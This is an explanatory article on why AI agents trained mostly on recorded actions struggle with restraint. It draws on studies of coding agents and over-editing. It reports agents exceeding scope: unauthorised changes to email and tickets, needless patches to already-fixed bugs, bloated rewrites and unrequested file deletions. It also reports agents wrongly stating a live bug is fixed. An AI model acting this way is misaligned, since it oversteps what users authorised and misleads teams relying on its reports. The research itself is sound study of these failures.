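# Teaching AI systems restraint when demonstrations only record actions taken

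## What does a record of actions leave out?

AI systems learn much of their behaviour from examples of what people did. A language model learns to write from finished text. A coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, edit them and run programs, learns from changes that programmers made to real software. A robot arm learns from recordings of a person steering it through a task. But people who do these jobs well also hold back. A programmer closes a bug report without changing the code because the bug is already gone, an editor cuts a paragraph, and an operator keeps the arm still until someone asks for a cup. These decisions leave few traces in the records, so it is unclear whether a model can learn restraint from data that mostly shows people acting.

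### Demonstrations, policies and footprints

A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour that developers train a model to imitate. A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that picks an action in each situation. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrated action from the situation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), where π is the policy and aᵢ is the action demonstrated in situation sᵢ. The sum has one term for every action that someone took and none for actions that someone considered and rejected. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, raising the probability of the demonstrated action lowers the combined probability of the others, without distinguishing sensible alternatives from harmful ones. The survey also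 warns that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy will meet.

A no-op is an action that changes nothing, such as a robot staying still for a step, an editor showing no suggestion, or an empty patch (a patch lists the lines to add to and remove from a program). In the formula above, a no-op is an action like any other, so cloning can learn no-ops if the demonstrations include them.

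An agent's footprint is everything it changes in its surroundings, wanted or not. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the unwanted part with a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of changes the user has authorised, plus a few bookkeeping changes that go with them, and software extracts the changes the agent made. Any change not on the list counts as unwanted. If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, the comment counts as unwanted even if it looks helpful. In tests of eleven language models, the agent made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Some of these changes may have been harmless, since the figures measure missing permission and not damage.

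### The training methods in outline

For language models, behaviour cloning is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a model that has already learned to continue text from the internet and train it further on prompts paired with good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of the desired answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

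Preference training works from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that preference training also shows a model which kinds of response to avoid. A pair in which no edit is preferred to a needless one would teach restraint quite directly, but someone has to create that pair. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparison data from models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a model trained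 to imitate people's actions will seldom give the rankers an answer that does nothing.

Reinforcement learning generally needs no demonstrations. The policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the result, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more probable. When a program can check the result, such as by running a project's tests on a patch, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training can also make a no-op (taking no action) more probable, but only if some training tasks reward it and the policy sometimes tries it.

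### Removing, declining and doing nothing

Restraint means limiting a system's footprint to what the task needs. It may mean removing something, such as a function that no other code calls. It may mean declining a request, or asking a question before acting on it. It can also mean doing nothing (a no-op) when there is nothing to refuse, as when the code on the screen needs no suggestion or nobody has asked the robot for anything. The opposite of restraint is action bias, a tendency to act when inaction would be right.

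How much a record shows of an agent's restraint depends on the form the restraint takes. A refusal in a conversation is text, so a contractor can write one as a demonstration. A deletion appears in a patch as removed lines. A no-op usually leaves no record. The harder part of declining is recognising when to do it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes ambiguous requests, such as one to forward a colleague's email when two messages have the same subject line. No changes are authorised in these cases because the agent should ask first. The models still made a change in 38.8% of those runs, although their instructions told them to ask a clarifying question instead of guessing.

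Deletion needs separate treatment because it makes the product smaller but the change larger. Suppose a programmer removes 400 lines of redundant code. Everyone who maintains the product has less to read, but the patch counts as large because patches are usually measured by the lines they touch. The deletion is what the user wanted if they asked for a clean-up, but it is unwanted and perhaps dangerous if they asked for a corrected spelling in an error message. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of coding assistants, traces data loss to unauthorised deletion or corruption of files and of the state of a repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history).

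Restraint is hard to reward with a single number. A penalty on the number of lines changed discourages clean-up as much as bloat, while a bonus for a shorter result encourages deletions nobody requested. Any workable measure has to take into account what the user wanted.

### Where inaction drops out

Information about inaction can be lost at four points: when people log their work, when engineers clean the log, when someone looks for what would have happened under the other choice, and when developers select the tasks.

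Decisions not to act can go missing when the record is first made. Most software projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores each change as a commit. Git's manual describes a commit that changes nothing as usually a mistake, and the program blocks one unless the user adds a special option. A programmer who studies a function for an hour and rightly leaves it alone therefore adds nothing to the history. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*, a post on GitHub's blog, Merchant and Hu describe a similar gap in the data their team first used to train a model to predict a programmer's next edit. The data came from pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers review before merging them into a project. Pull requests showed only the final state of the code, missed the edits that programmers had abandoned, and held almost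 no cases where the correct action was to leave the code alone. The resulting model was still too hesitant, so a shortage of such cases does not by itself determine whether a model will act too often or too rarely.

Recordings of robots do include pauses, but engineers often remove them as noise. The team behind *OpenVLA* (2024), a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, removed motionless steps from its training data because policies otherwise imitated them and froze. This filtering prevents the freezing, but *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is also one reason training data contain no samples in which the robot should hold still.

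Even a complete log of actions omits the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. If a team merges a patch and users stop complaining, the complaints might have stopped anyway because the users were about to upgrade. Nobody can tell from the log whether they would have. This matters for offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed log of actions and rewards without trying anything new.

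Task selection has probably shaped coding agents the most, and the method is public. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that later collections copy. A model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code, and has to write a patch. To find such tasks, the researchers gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran each candidate's new tests without and with the rest of the pull request, and kept the candidate only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it (a fail-to-pass test). This left 2,294 tasks.

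An empty patch leaves the code as it was, so the fail-to-pass test still fails and the task counts as unsolved. Doing nothing therefore scores zero on all 2,294 tasks. A pull request that only deletes dead code doesn't change what the program does, so normally no test goes from failing to passing and the filter discards it. Deletions pass the filter only when they are part of a fix.

The tests also do little to limit excess. Besides the fail-to-pass tests, a median of 51 tests per task check that existing functions still work. A patch fails if it breaks any of these, but it can fix the bug, add 200 harmless lines and still pass.

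Researchers who want thousands of tasks have good reason to rely on tests that change from failing to passing, because they need an automatic way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. But the tests for a stale report already pass before the agent starts, and they still pass whether the agent does nothing or makes a pointless but harmless edit. Catching the pointless edit requires checking the patch itself.

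In a benchmark, the omission affects only what researchers measure, but researchers now use the same filters to choose training data. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests for fine-tuning. They dropped the test requirement for this set, but each pair still ends in a patch. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) built a collection for reinforcement learning, starting from 29.5 million pull requests. About 8.6 million had tests, 805,598 of those were also tied to an issue, and 32,079 tasks remained after further checks, every one with a fail-to-pass test. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which offers 45,320 ready-made environments for training coding agents, requires "non-empty patches to non-test code". *Longtail-SWE* (November 2026), a collection for less common programming languages, accepts only merged pull requests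 that are linked to an issue.

If every training task requires a code change, an agent learning by reinforcement is never rewarded for leaving the code alone, and training makes it less likely to do so. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents bugs that were already fixed and counted an empty patch as correct. They found a bias toward action and named this kind of training as the likely source, but they did not test the explanation by training a model on a different mix of tasks.

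### One hundred bug reports

Suppose a software team receives 100 bug reports. The team patches the 80 that describe live bugs. The other 20 are stale because earlier changes already fixed the bugs, so the team closes them without a commit, and the commit history leaves them out. A share of one in five is plausible. Gloaguen and colleagues, citing a 2013 study by Cavalcanti and colleagues, report that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

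A developer now collects the team's merged patches and clones a policy from them. The corpus holds 80 records, each pairing a report with a patch. If p is the probability that the policy patches a report, the likelihood of the corpus is p⁸⁰, which is largest at p = 1. If the corpus had also held the 20 closures, the likelihood would have been p⁸⁰(1 − p)²⁰. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 80/p = 20/(1 − p), so the likelihood would have been largest at p = 0.8, the team's true rate. The policy cloned from the merged patches alone has p = 1, so it patches all 20 stale reports.

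Collecting more merged patches does not show how often the team chose not to patch. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) contains a proof about actions that go missing by chance, in which a demonstrator has three actions and rarely takes two of them. If there are few enough demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that neither rare action appears, and the clone then gives both a probability of exactly zero. Reinforcement learning that starts from such a clone will never try them, so it cannot discover that they earn reward. In a full log, such gaps close as the log grows. If a fifth of the team's decisions are closures, the chance that 20 randomly chosen entries contain none is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. In the corpus of merged patches, closures stay missing at any size, because an entry exists only where the team patched. A team that patched 5 reports in 100 would leave a smaller corpus,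 also made up entirely of patches. No method can distinguish a patch rate of 0.8 from one of 0.05 using these records alone.

Recovering the rate would still not be enough. A policy that learned p = 0.8 but could not tell live reports from stale ones would patch four fifths of each. It would make 16 needless patches and, worse, leave 16 real bugs unfixed.

| | Live reports patched (of 80) | Stale reports patched (of 20) |
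|---|---|---|
| The team | 80 | 0 |
| Clone of the merged patches | 80 | 20 |
| Clone of the full log that ignores what a report describes | 64 on average | 16 on average |
| Clone of the full log that can tell live from stale | 80 | 0 |

A real language model is more than a single number p. It may have read discussions that end with somebody noting that a bug is already fixed, and a coding agent can run the program to check. A model trained to imitate merged patches therefore won't necessarily patch every stale report. But any caution it shows must come from something other than the 80 records, which all train it to patch.

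The model could learn about the missing 20 reports from extra data, an assumption or a reward. The extra data might be the closed reports themselves, which the team's issue tracker may still hold although the code history does not, or all 100 reports with no note of what the team did about each. The assumption might be an estimate of the share of stale reports, or a claim about how the 80 recorded ones came to be recorded. The reward might give credit for an empty patch when the code is already right. Each of these can also lead to over-abstention. Abstention means deliberately making no change or giving no answer, and over-abstention means doing so when action was needed. In the example, a policy that has learned to close reports could correctly close 20 of them, but it could also close any of the other 80 and leave a live bug unfixed.

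## How much do coding agents do that the task does not need?

In the example of 100 bug reports, a policy cloned from merged patches edits the code for all 20 stale reports. Real coding agents show only somewhat more restraint. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents changed already correct code in 35 to 65% of cases, which would mean 7 to 13 needless patches for the 20 stale reports. Agents also do too much when the bug is real, fixing it and then changing code that had nothing wrong with it. Researchers have measured this excess on short functions and on whole software projects.

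### Reports of bugs that no longer exist

Gloaguen and colleagues built their benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 random tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench that software engineers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. For each task, they applied the developers' own fix before giving the agent the original bug report. The agent could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty, and the abstention rate is the share of tasks on which it made no other change.

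The study covered five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. Each worked through a harness, the program that lets a model open files and run commands. The agents had a working installation of the software and the project's full history, in which the latest commit was the fix itself. Even with these advantages, no model abstained on more than 67% of the tasks when it received only the bug report.

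To see how much the wording of the request matters, the researchers tried four prompts on two of the models.

| Prompt | Abstention, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abstention, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| A request to edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

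The third row is surprising because an agent that tries to trigger a bug and fails has the evidence it needs to stop, yet the instruction to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate by 13 points. This may be partly because the prompt then tells the agent to fix the issue, which implies that there is one. Abstention rose only when the prompt also said that abstaining was acceptable. In a test of GPT-5.3 Codex in a different harness, abstention similarly rose from 57.6% to 83.5%.

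Allowing the agents to abstain did not make them worse at ordinary repairs. On the original tasks, where the bug was still present, Sonnet solved 72.5% with the prompt that allowed abstaining and 72.0% with the bug report alone. GPT-5.4 mini solved 65.5% and 60.8%, respectively.

Agents also abstained more when the evidence was easier to find. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project history and left the agents to install the software themselves, abstention with the plain bug report fell to 50.0% for Sonnet and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. When they added a test for the reported bug, which passed because the bug was already fixed, the rates rose to 72.7% and 70.0%. Both models still made needless edits in more than a quarter of cases where they could have confirmed with a single command that the program worked.

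### What the agents did before editing

The logs of Sonnet's runs give some idea of where the needless edits come from. Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 logs by hand to define ten kinds of behaviour, then had GPT-5.4 label each run from its commands and their output. About 80% of GPT-5.4's labels matched a human label, and it found 75% of the labels that humans had assigned.

With the plain bug report, Sonnet abstained in 130 runs and edited the program in 70. It looked at the project history in 64% of the runs where it abstained and 31% of those where it edited. It tried to reproduce the bug before making any edit in 49% of the abstaining runs and 30% of the editing runs. The edits had little to do with the report. In 87% of the editing runs, Sonnet fixed a similar problem that nobody had reported, and in 47% it made a change that did not affect the program's behaviour.

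In 91% of the runs where it abstained and 26% of the runs where it edited, Sonnet stated that the bug was already fixed. It therefore edited in 18 runs despite stating that there was nothing to fix. In the other 52 editing runs it never reached that conclusion, so most of the needless edits with the plain prompt followed a failure to notice that the bug was fixed.

The instruction to reproduce the bug corrected much of that failure. Sonnet now recognised that the bug was already fixed in 159 of 200 runs, up from 136. But it abstained in only 131, so in at least 28 runs it edited the code despite recognising the fix. With explicit permission to abstain, it recognised the fix in 162 runs and abstained in 161. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is what an agent counts as success, more than its ability to notice a fixed bug. The results from these two prompts support them,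 because recognition hardly changed while abstention rose by 15 percentage points. Their conclusion fits the plain prompt less well, because Sonnet often did not check for the bug under that prompt.

More reasoning did not help much. GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate rose from 61.5% at the lowest of four settings for how much it reasons before acting to 65.8% at the highest. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. In the main experiment, which also used the highest setting, the same model abstained 60.5% of the time. Two runs of the same test therefore differed by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3-point rise from the lowest setting to the highest.

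### Bugs that somebody half fixed

A prompt that encourages abstention could simply make an agent passive. To check, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the original tasks and left its failed patches in the code. This gave 150 tasks in which someone appeared to have dealt with the bug but the program was still wrong. Leaving the code unchanged in these tasks is over-abstention.

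| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 wrongly abstained | Sonnet 4.6 fixed the bug | GPT-5.4 mini wrongly abstained | GPT-5.4 mini fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 70.7% | 8.7% | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| Reproduce, then abstain or fix | 81.3% | 6.0% | 93.6% | 2.9% |

The prompt that worked best on stale reports made over-abstention worse. It lowered the share of bugs fixed by two to three points, which is within the margin of error. The drop was small mainly because the agents fixed so few of these bugs to begin with. Without the failed patch in the code, Sonnet solved 27.3% of the same tasks and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%, so the patch reduced fixes far more than the change of prompt did. The prompt also tells the agent to report that the bug is gone, so if the agent wrongly abstains, a team that trusts the report will close a bug that still exists.

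The value of the permissive prompt depends on the reports a team receives. With it, Sonnet makes about 15 fewer needless edits per 100 stale reports but wrongly abstains about 11 more times per 100 half-fixed bugs. A team whose tracker is full of duplicates would benefit from it.

The table also casts doubt on the abstentions that looked correct. With the plain bug report, both models left half-fixed code alone more often than correct code (70.7% against 65.0% for Sonnet, and 77.3% against 60.5% for GPT-5.4 mini). The comparison is loose, because a weaker model had already failed the half-fixed tasks and they are probably harder to judge. Still, if the agents were checking whether the program worked, they should have left correct code alone more often. Some of them may have abstained because they saw a recent change that looked like a fix.

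### Measuring excess inside a correct fix

FixedBench records whether an agent edited the program but not how much it changed. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) measures the size of the edits. In one example, a function has an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, conversions between number formats, handling for missing values and a routine to resample a curve. Its version and the one-line fix pass the same five tests. The researchers gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that always passed the tests, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

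Measuring how much an agent changes unnecessarily requires knowing the smallest adequate fix, which is usually a matter of opinion for real bugs. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the bugs themselves. They took 400 working functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with tests, and changed one or two small details in each, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or shifting a list index by one. They kept a function only if the change made its tests fail. The known fix is to undo the change. The functions average about ten lines, and no known fix changes more than two lines. Half of the fixes alter a single token (a basic unit of code such as a name, an operator or a bracket).

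The measure of excess uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Let d(X, Y) be the Levenshtein distance between two functions, counted in tokens and divided by the length of the longer one. Comments and formatting do not count. If C is the broken function, G the known fix and M the model's version, the excess edit distance is

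E = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

Suppose the broken function has 60 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them. The known fix scores 1/60, or about 0.02. If a model returns a 120-token version that is 70 token edits away from the broken function, it scores 70/120, or about 0.58. The excess is the difference, about 0.57. A model that makes exactly the known fix has an excess of zero. Because the divisor grows with the length of the rewrite, the excess cannot reach 1, and very large rewrites score only a little higher than large ones.

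Zhu and colleagues also calculated added cognitive complexity, a score that rises when a repair introduces more branches or nests them more deeply. To test both measures, they had three programmers with five to ten years of experience compare 100 pairs of working repairs without seeing the scores or the names of the models. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear majority, the programmers found the repair with the lower excess easier to review, and in 96.9% they found it more faithful to the original. Added complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time. The programmers knew the researchers, but this probably matters little because they judged blind.

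### How models over-edit

Models often over-edited, some much more than others. The table gives results for six models without extended reasoning, first with a prompt that only requested a fix to the function, and then with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the prompt.

| Model | Tests passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Tests passed, with clause | Excess, with clause |
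|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.079 | 91.2% | 0.049 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |

Many repairs had little or no excess, which the averages do not show. Zhu and colleagues collected 10,000 repairs from five models for a closer analysis, and 8,195 passed the tests. About a third of the passing repairs were no larger than the known fix. Half had an excess above 0.1, but only 530, or 6%, had an excess of 0.5 or more.

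GPT-5.5 sorted those 530 large repairs into types, and a repair could belong to several.

| Type of over-editing | Share of large repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and fallbacks for inputs the task does not mention | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 had to correct one check on numeric data and added JSON parsing and tests for infinite values |
| Solving the task afresh instead of repairing the code | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
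| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote its measurements as one JSON array, where the original wrote one record per line |
| Extra features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added a curve, a legend and a grid to a plot |
| Backup data or resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a hard-coded list of common words |

The changed outputs are the most worrying type. An unneeded check takes up some of a reviewer's time, but a program that reads one record per line will fail when it receives an array, and the tests did not catch the difference. The share of changed outputs is also less certain than the others, because when Zhu and colleagues had five models label a sample, the labels agreed least on this type.

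Excess rewriting was highest, at 0.353, for errors in the bounds of a slice (an expression that selects part of a list), even though the models repaired 87% of these bugs correctly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a single wrong token can look like a sign of a wider fault, such as a missing check on the input.

Bigger models were not reliably more restrained. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, bug-fixing ability generally grew with size, but excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Extended reasoning also had mixed effects. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made slightly smaller repairs, GPT-5.5's repairs stayed about the same size but became more complex, and GPT-5.4's average excess rose from 0.33 to 0.39. These mixed effects and the flat trend in FixedBench make it unlikely that insufficient reasoning causes over-editing.

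The added clause had a much clearer effect. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and added complexity fell by 26.6%, while the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. On one model, Qwen3-14B, stricter wording that limited edits to three lines cut excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged. That limit suits a benchmark in which every known fix fits in two lines, but it would rule out the correct fix for a bug that needs ten.

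### Patches from 28 repair systems

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) examined patches to real software projects rather than to ten-line functions with artificial bugs. The patches came from 28 repair systems on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in November 2025. For each task a system solved, they divided the number of lines it added and deleted by the number the project's developers added and deleted in their own patch. They then averaged these ratios for each system and subtracted 100%.

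All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median system made 121.78% more total changes and edited 13% more files. Its patches increased cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, by 44% more than the developers' patches did.

A few very large patches can raise an average of ratios well above the typical ratio. If nine patches are the same size as the developers' and a tenth is 13 times as large, the average ratio is 2.2, or 120% more. Developers often fix a bug by changing a line or two, so even a modest addition produces a large ratio. The median of 121.78% therefore does not mean that a typical patch was more than twice the size of the developers' own.

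Some of the extra lines were tests, or scripts that reproduce the bug, which agents often write and then leave in the patch. Luo and colleagues checked for such files by hand. In the most extreme system, built on GLM 4.6, patches averaged 15,143% more changes than the developers', and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained test or reproduction files. Five systems left no such files, yet their patches were still between 18% and 98% larger than the developers'. That range is probably a better guide to how much unneeded program code these systems write. Three of the 28 systems, including a fairly simple one called Agentless, increased the length of the program by less than the developers did, so using a language model does not inevitably cause bloat.

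Higher-ranked systems tended to write larger patches. The 12 highest-ranked averaged 223% more changes than the developers, against 118% for the 12 lowest-ranked. Systems that revised a patch over several rounds averaged 406% more changes, against 96% for those that did not. The groups in both comparisons overlap heavily. On the short functions, by contrast, the models that passed the most tests also made some of the smallest edits. Rewriting a nearly correct function gives a model more chances to break it, which would lower the scores of models that over-edit. On the leaderboard, each extra round of revision gives a system another chance to reach a working patch, but also to add code.

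Both this survey and FixedBench depend on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tests are flawed and that its material has leaked into models' training data. The leak probably does not explain the excess, because a model that remembered the developers' patch would tend to write something close to it, which would make the survey's figures too low. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that FixedBench avoids the problem because the correct answer there is an empty patch, whatever the model remembers. Memory could help a model recognise the fix in the code, but in that case agents would abstain even less often on unfamiliar projects.

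### Asking for smaller changes

The survey appears to contradict the other studies on whether telling a model to keep patches small has much effect. Luo and colleagues read the papers and code behind the 28 systems to see which ones gave this instruction. Systems with an explicit instruction averaged 209% more changes than the developers, systems with no instruction averaged 191%, and systems that only hinted at small changes averaged 50%. The researchers conclude that minimality prompts barely affect patch size.

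But Luo and colleagues compared different systems, which also differ in their models, tools and number of steps. A team may well have added the instruction because its agent was writing bloated patches. In that case, the instruction would be associated with large patches even if it made them smaller. Luo and colleagues describe the result only as an association. Zhu and colleagues kept the model and the task the same and changed only one clause of the prompt, so the reduction they measured can be attributed to that clause. Gloaguen and colleagues did the same with permission to abstain. These two controlled experiments deserve more weight in judging whether instructions have any effect.

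The effect is less certain to carry over to large projects. A model repairing a short function answers once, soon after reading the instruction, while an agent in a large project may take dozens of steps and read many files before it finishes. FixedBench uses full projects, but it tests whether an agent edits at all, not how much it changes when an edit is needed. The missing experiment would run one agent twice on the same real bugs, with and without a request for a small patch.

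Luo and colleagues ran one controlled test on full projects. They gave finished patches from four systems to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and prompted it to make them more concise. SWE-agent's patches went from making 691% more changes than the developers' patches to 42% more, and OpenHands's went from 127% more to 8% more. But each system also lost between 29 and 44 of the tasks it had solved, or roughly 8 to 15% of them. Shortening code without breaking it may be harder in a large project because a line that looks superfluous may serve code in another file, whereas in a ten-line function a model can see nearly everything its edit could affect. RECAP, a smaller model that Luo and colleagues trained to shorten patches, avoided most of the losses.

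### When a larger patch is justified

Some of what these studies count as excess is legitimate. Zhu and colleagues had a single annotator examine 100 working repairs with high excess, without knowing which model had written them. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide about four. The valid alternatives make up about 18% of the 96 clear cases, with a margin of error of around seven points either way. The benchmark also favours small fixes by design, since the researchers made each bug by changing a token or two in a correct function. The share of reasonable large patches is likely to be higher in real projects, where the developers' patch is only one of several good solutions and may not be the smallest.

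Tests are another source of apparent excess. Luo and colleagues count lines in test files towards the size of a patch, while FixedBench ignores them. On FixedBench, the Sonnet agent added a test in 69% of the runs where it left the program alone and in 41% of those where it edited the program. Counting all changed lines would have made some of the most restrained runs look wasteful. A new test for a fixed bug can be useful because it can reveal if the bug returns.

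The right size for a patch also depends on what the user asked for, and a benchmark can account for this if someone who knows the project sets the limits. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built such a benchmark by recruiting maintainers of well-known open-source projects, who decide which changes to merge, to write the tasks and marking criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the latest version, which largely keeps it.

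One of their criteria is scope. A maintainer can list the files that a patch may change, must not change or must delete, and can limit how many lines change, how much the program grows or how many files are involved. For finer limits, a language model checks whether the edits stay inside a particular part of a file, such as a single function. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that maintainers decide would stop them from merging it, even if the program works.

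This allows a large patch where the task calls for one. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the user asks for a new function to print warnings and wants it used for every warning in the project, so a small patch confined to one file would be wrong. The new version puts more weight on such cases through what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a bug reported in one part of the program also exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both, although nobody mentioned the second. The excess measure of Zhu and colleagues assumes a known local fix, so it would count an edit outside the reported fault against the model.

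FrontierCode 2.0 also covers more recent models than the studies of needless edits do. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. These scores do not show whether newer models over-edit less, because they combine every criterion, and a zero may come from a broken feature, a poor design or an edit outside the permitted files. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in the previous version. In 80% of the tasks they differ from the patch that the project originally merged, so the maintainers did not treat the merged patches as ideal. An agent that always makes the smallest edit would do badly on this benchmark because it would miss the second copy of a bug, as would an agent that breaks the limits on scope by tidying whatever it finds.

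## Where does the preference for adding come from?

Coding agents write unnecessary code and often avoid deleting code when a task calls for it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models' patches with the developers' own on 197 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all five models had solved. In an average task, the models left in place 28% to 35% of the lines that the developers had deleted. When the deletions are pooled across tasks, the models edited the right file for more than 92% of them but removed the exact line for only 45% to 52%.

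The preference for adding could come from the text that models learn from, since the people who wrote it may prefer adding too. It could also come from preference training, if the people who compare answers favour longer ones, or from reinforcement learning on tasks that reward only changes. All three may contribute, but the first calls for different data, the second for different ratings and the third for different tasks.

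### People overlook removal

In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues gave people problems that they could solve by adding or removing something. In one task, participants shaded or erased squares on a grid to make a pattern symmetrical. Of 94 people, 73 added squares, 18 removed them and three kept the number the same, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*.

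These people may have liked the fuller pattern better. Researchers used a Lego experiment to test whether people overlook removal. They offered 197 people on a university lawn a dollar to steady a roof that rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar. Each added piece cost ten cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block and let the roof rest on the pillar, and 40 of the 98 people who got only these instructions did so. The researchers told the other 99 that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them removed the block. Removal was free for both groups, so about one person in five had probably overlooked it rather than rejected it. In further experiments, people removed more after three practice runs and less when the researchers distracted them with unrelated information.

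The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. When a new university president asked for suggestions, only 11% of the answers involved removing an existing rule, practice or programme, according to a commentary in *Nature* excerpted on Slashdot.

Later studies confirm the preference but make it look less universal. Fillon and colleagues (2022) successfully replicated *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, according to FORRT's atlas of replications. Their participants came up with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) reports mixed results from 55 Swedish and American adults. On grids whose patterns did not hint at a complete shape, the adults added and removed about equally. In the Lego task, a bias toward adding appeared only when the researchers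 grouped people who both added and removed pieces with those who only added. Swedish adults removed more than Americans, and children aged nine and ten added more than adults on the grids. A sample of 55 could easily miss a moderate bias. Reversing the order in which the instructions mentioned adding and removing made no difference, which rules out the simple explanation that people add because adding is mentioned first.

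It is less clear why people prefer to add. In an interview with the University of Virginia, Adams speculated that people can more easily point to an addition as their own contribution and may get more praise for it. Both reasons could also apply to people who rate a model's answers.

### What English associates with improvement

If people overlook removal, their writing may show the same bias, and a language model trained on that writing could learn it. In *More is Better*, Winter, Fischer and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of speech, fiction, news, magazines and academic prose. "Add" occurs 200 times as often as "subtract", "increase" 7.4 times as often as "decrease", and "more" 2.4 times as often as "less". In all seven pairs they checked, the word associated with addition was more common. The ratio for "subtract"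 overstates the bias, because English speakers usually say "remove", "cut" or "delete" when they take something away. The ratios for everyday words like "more" and "less" are probably a better guide.

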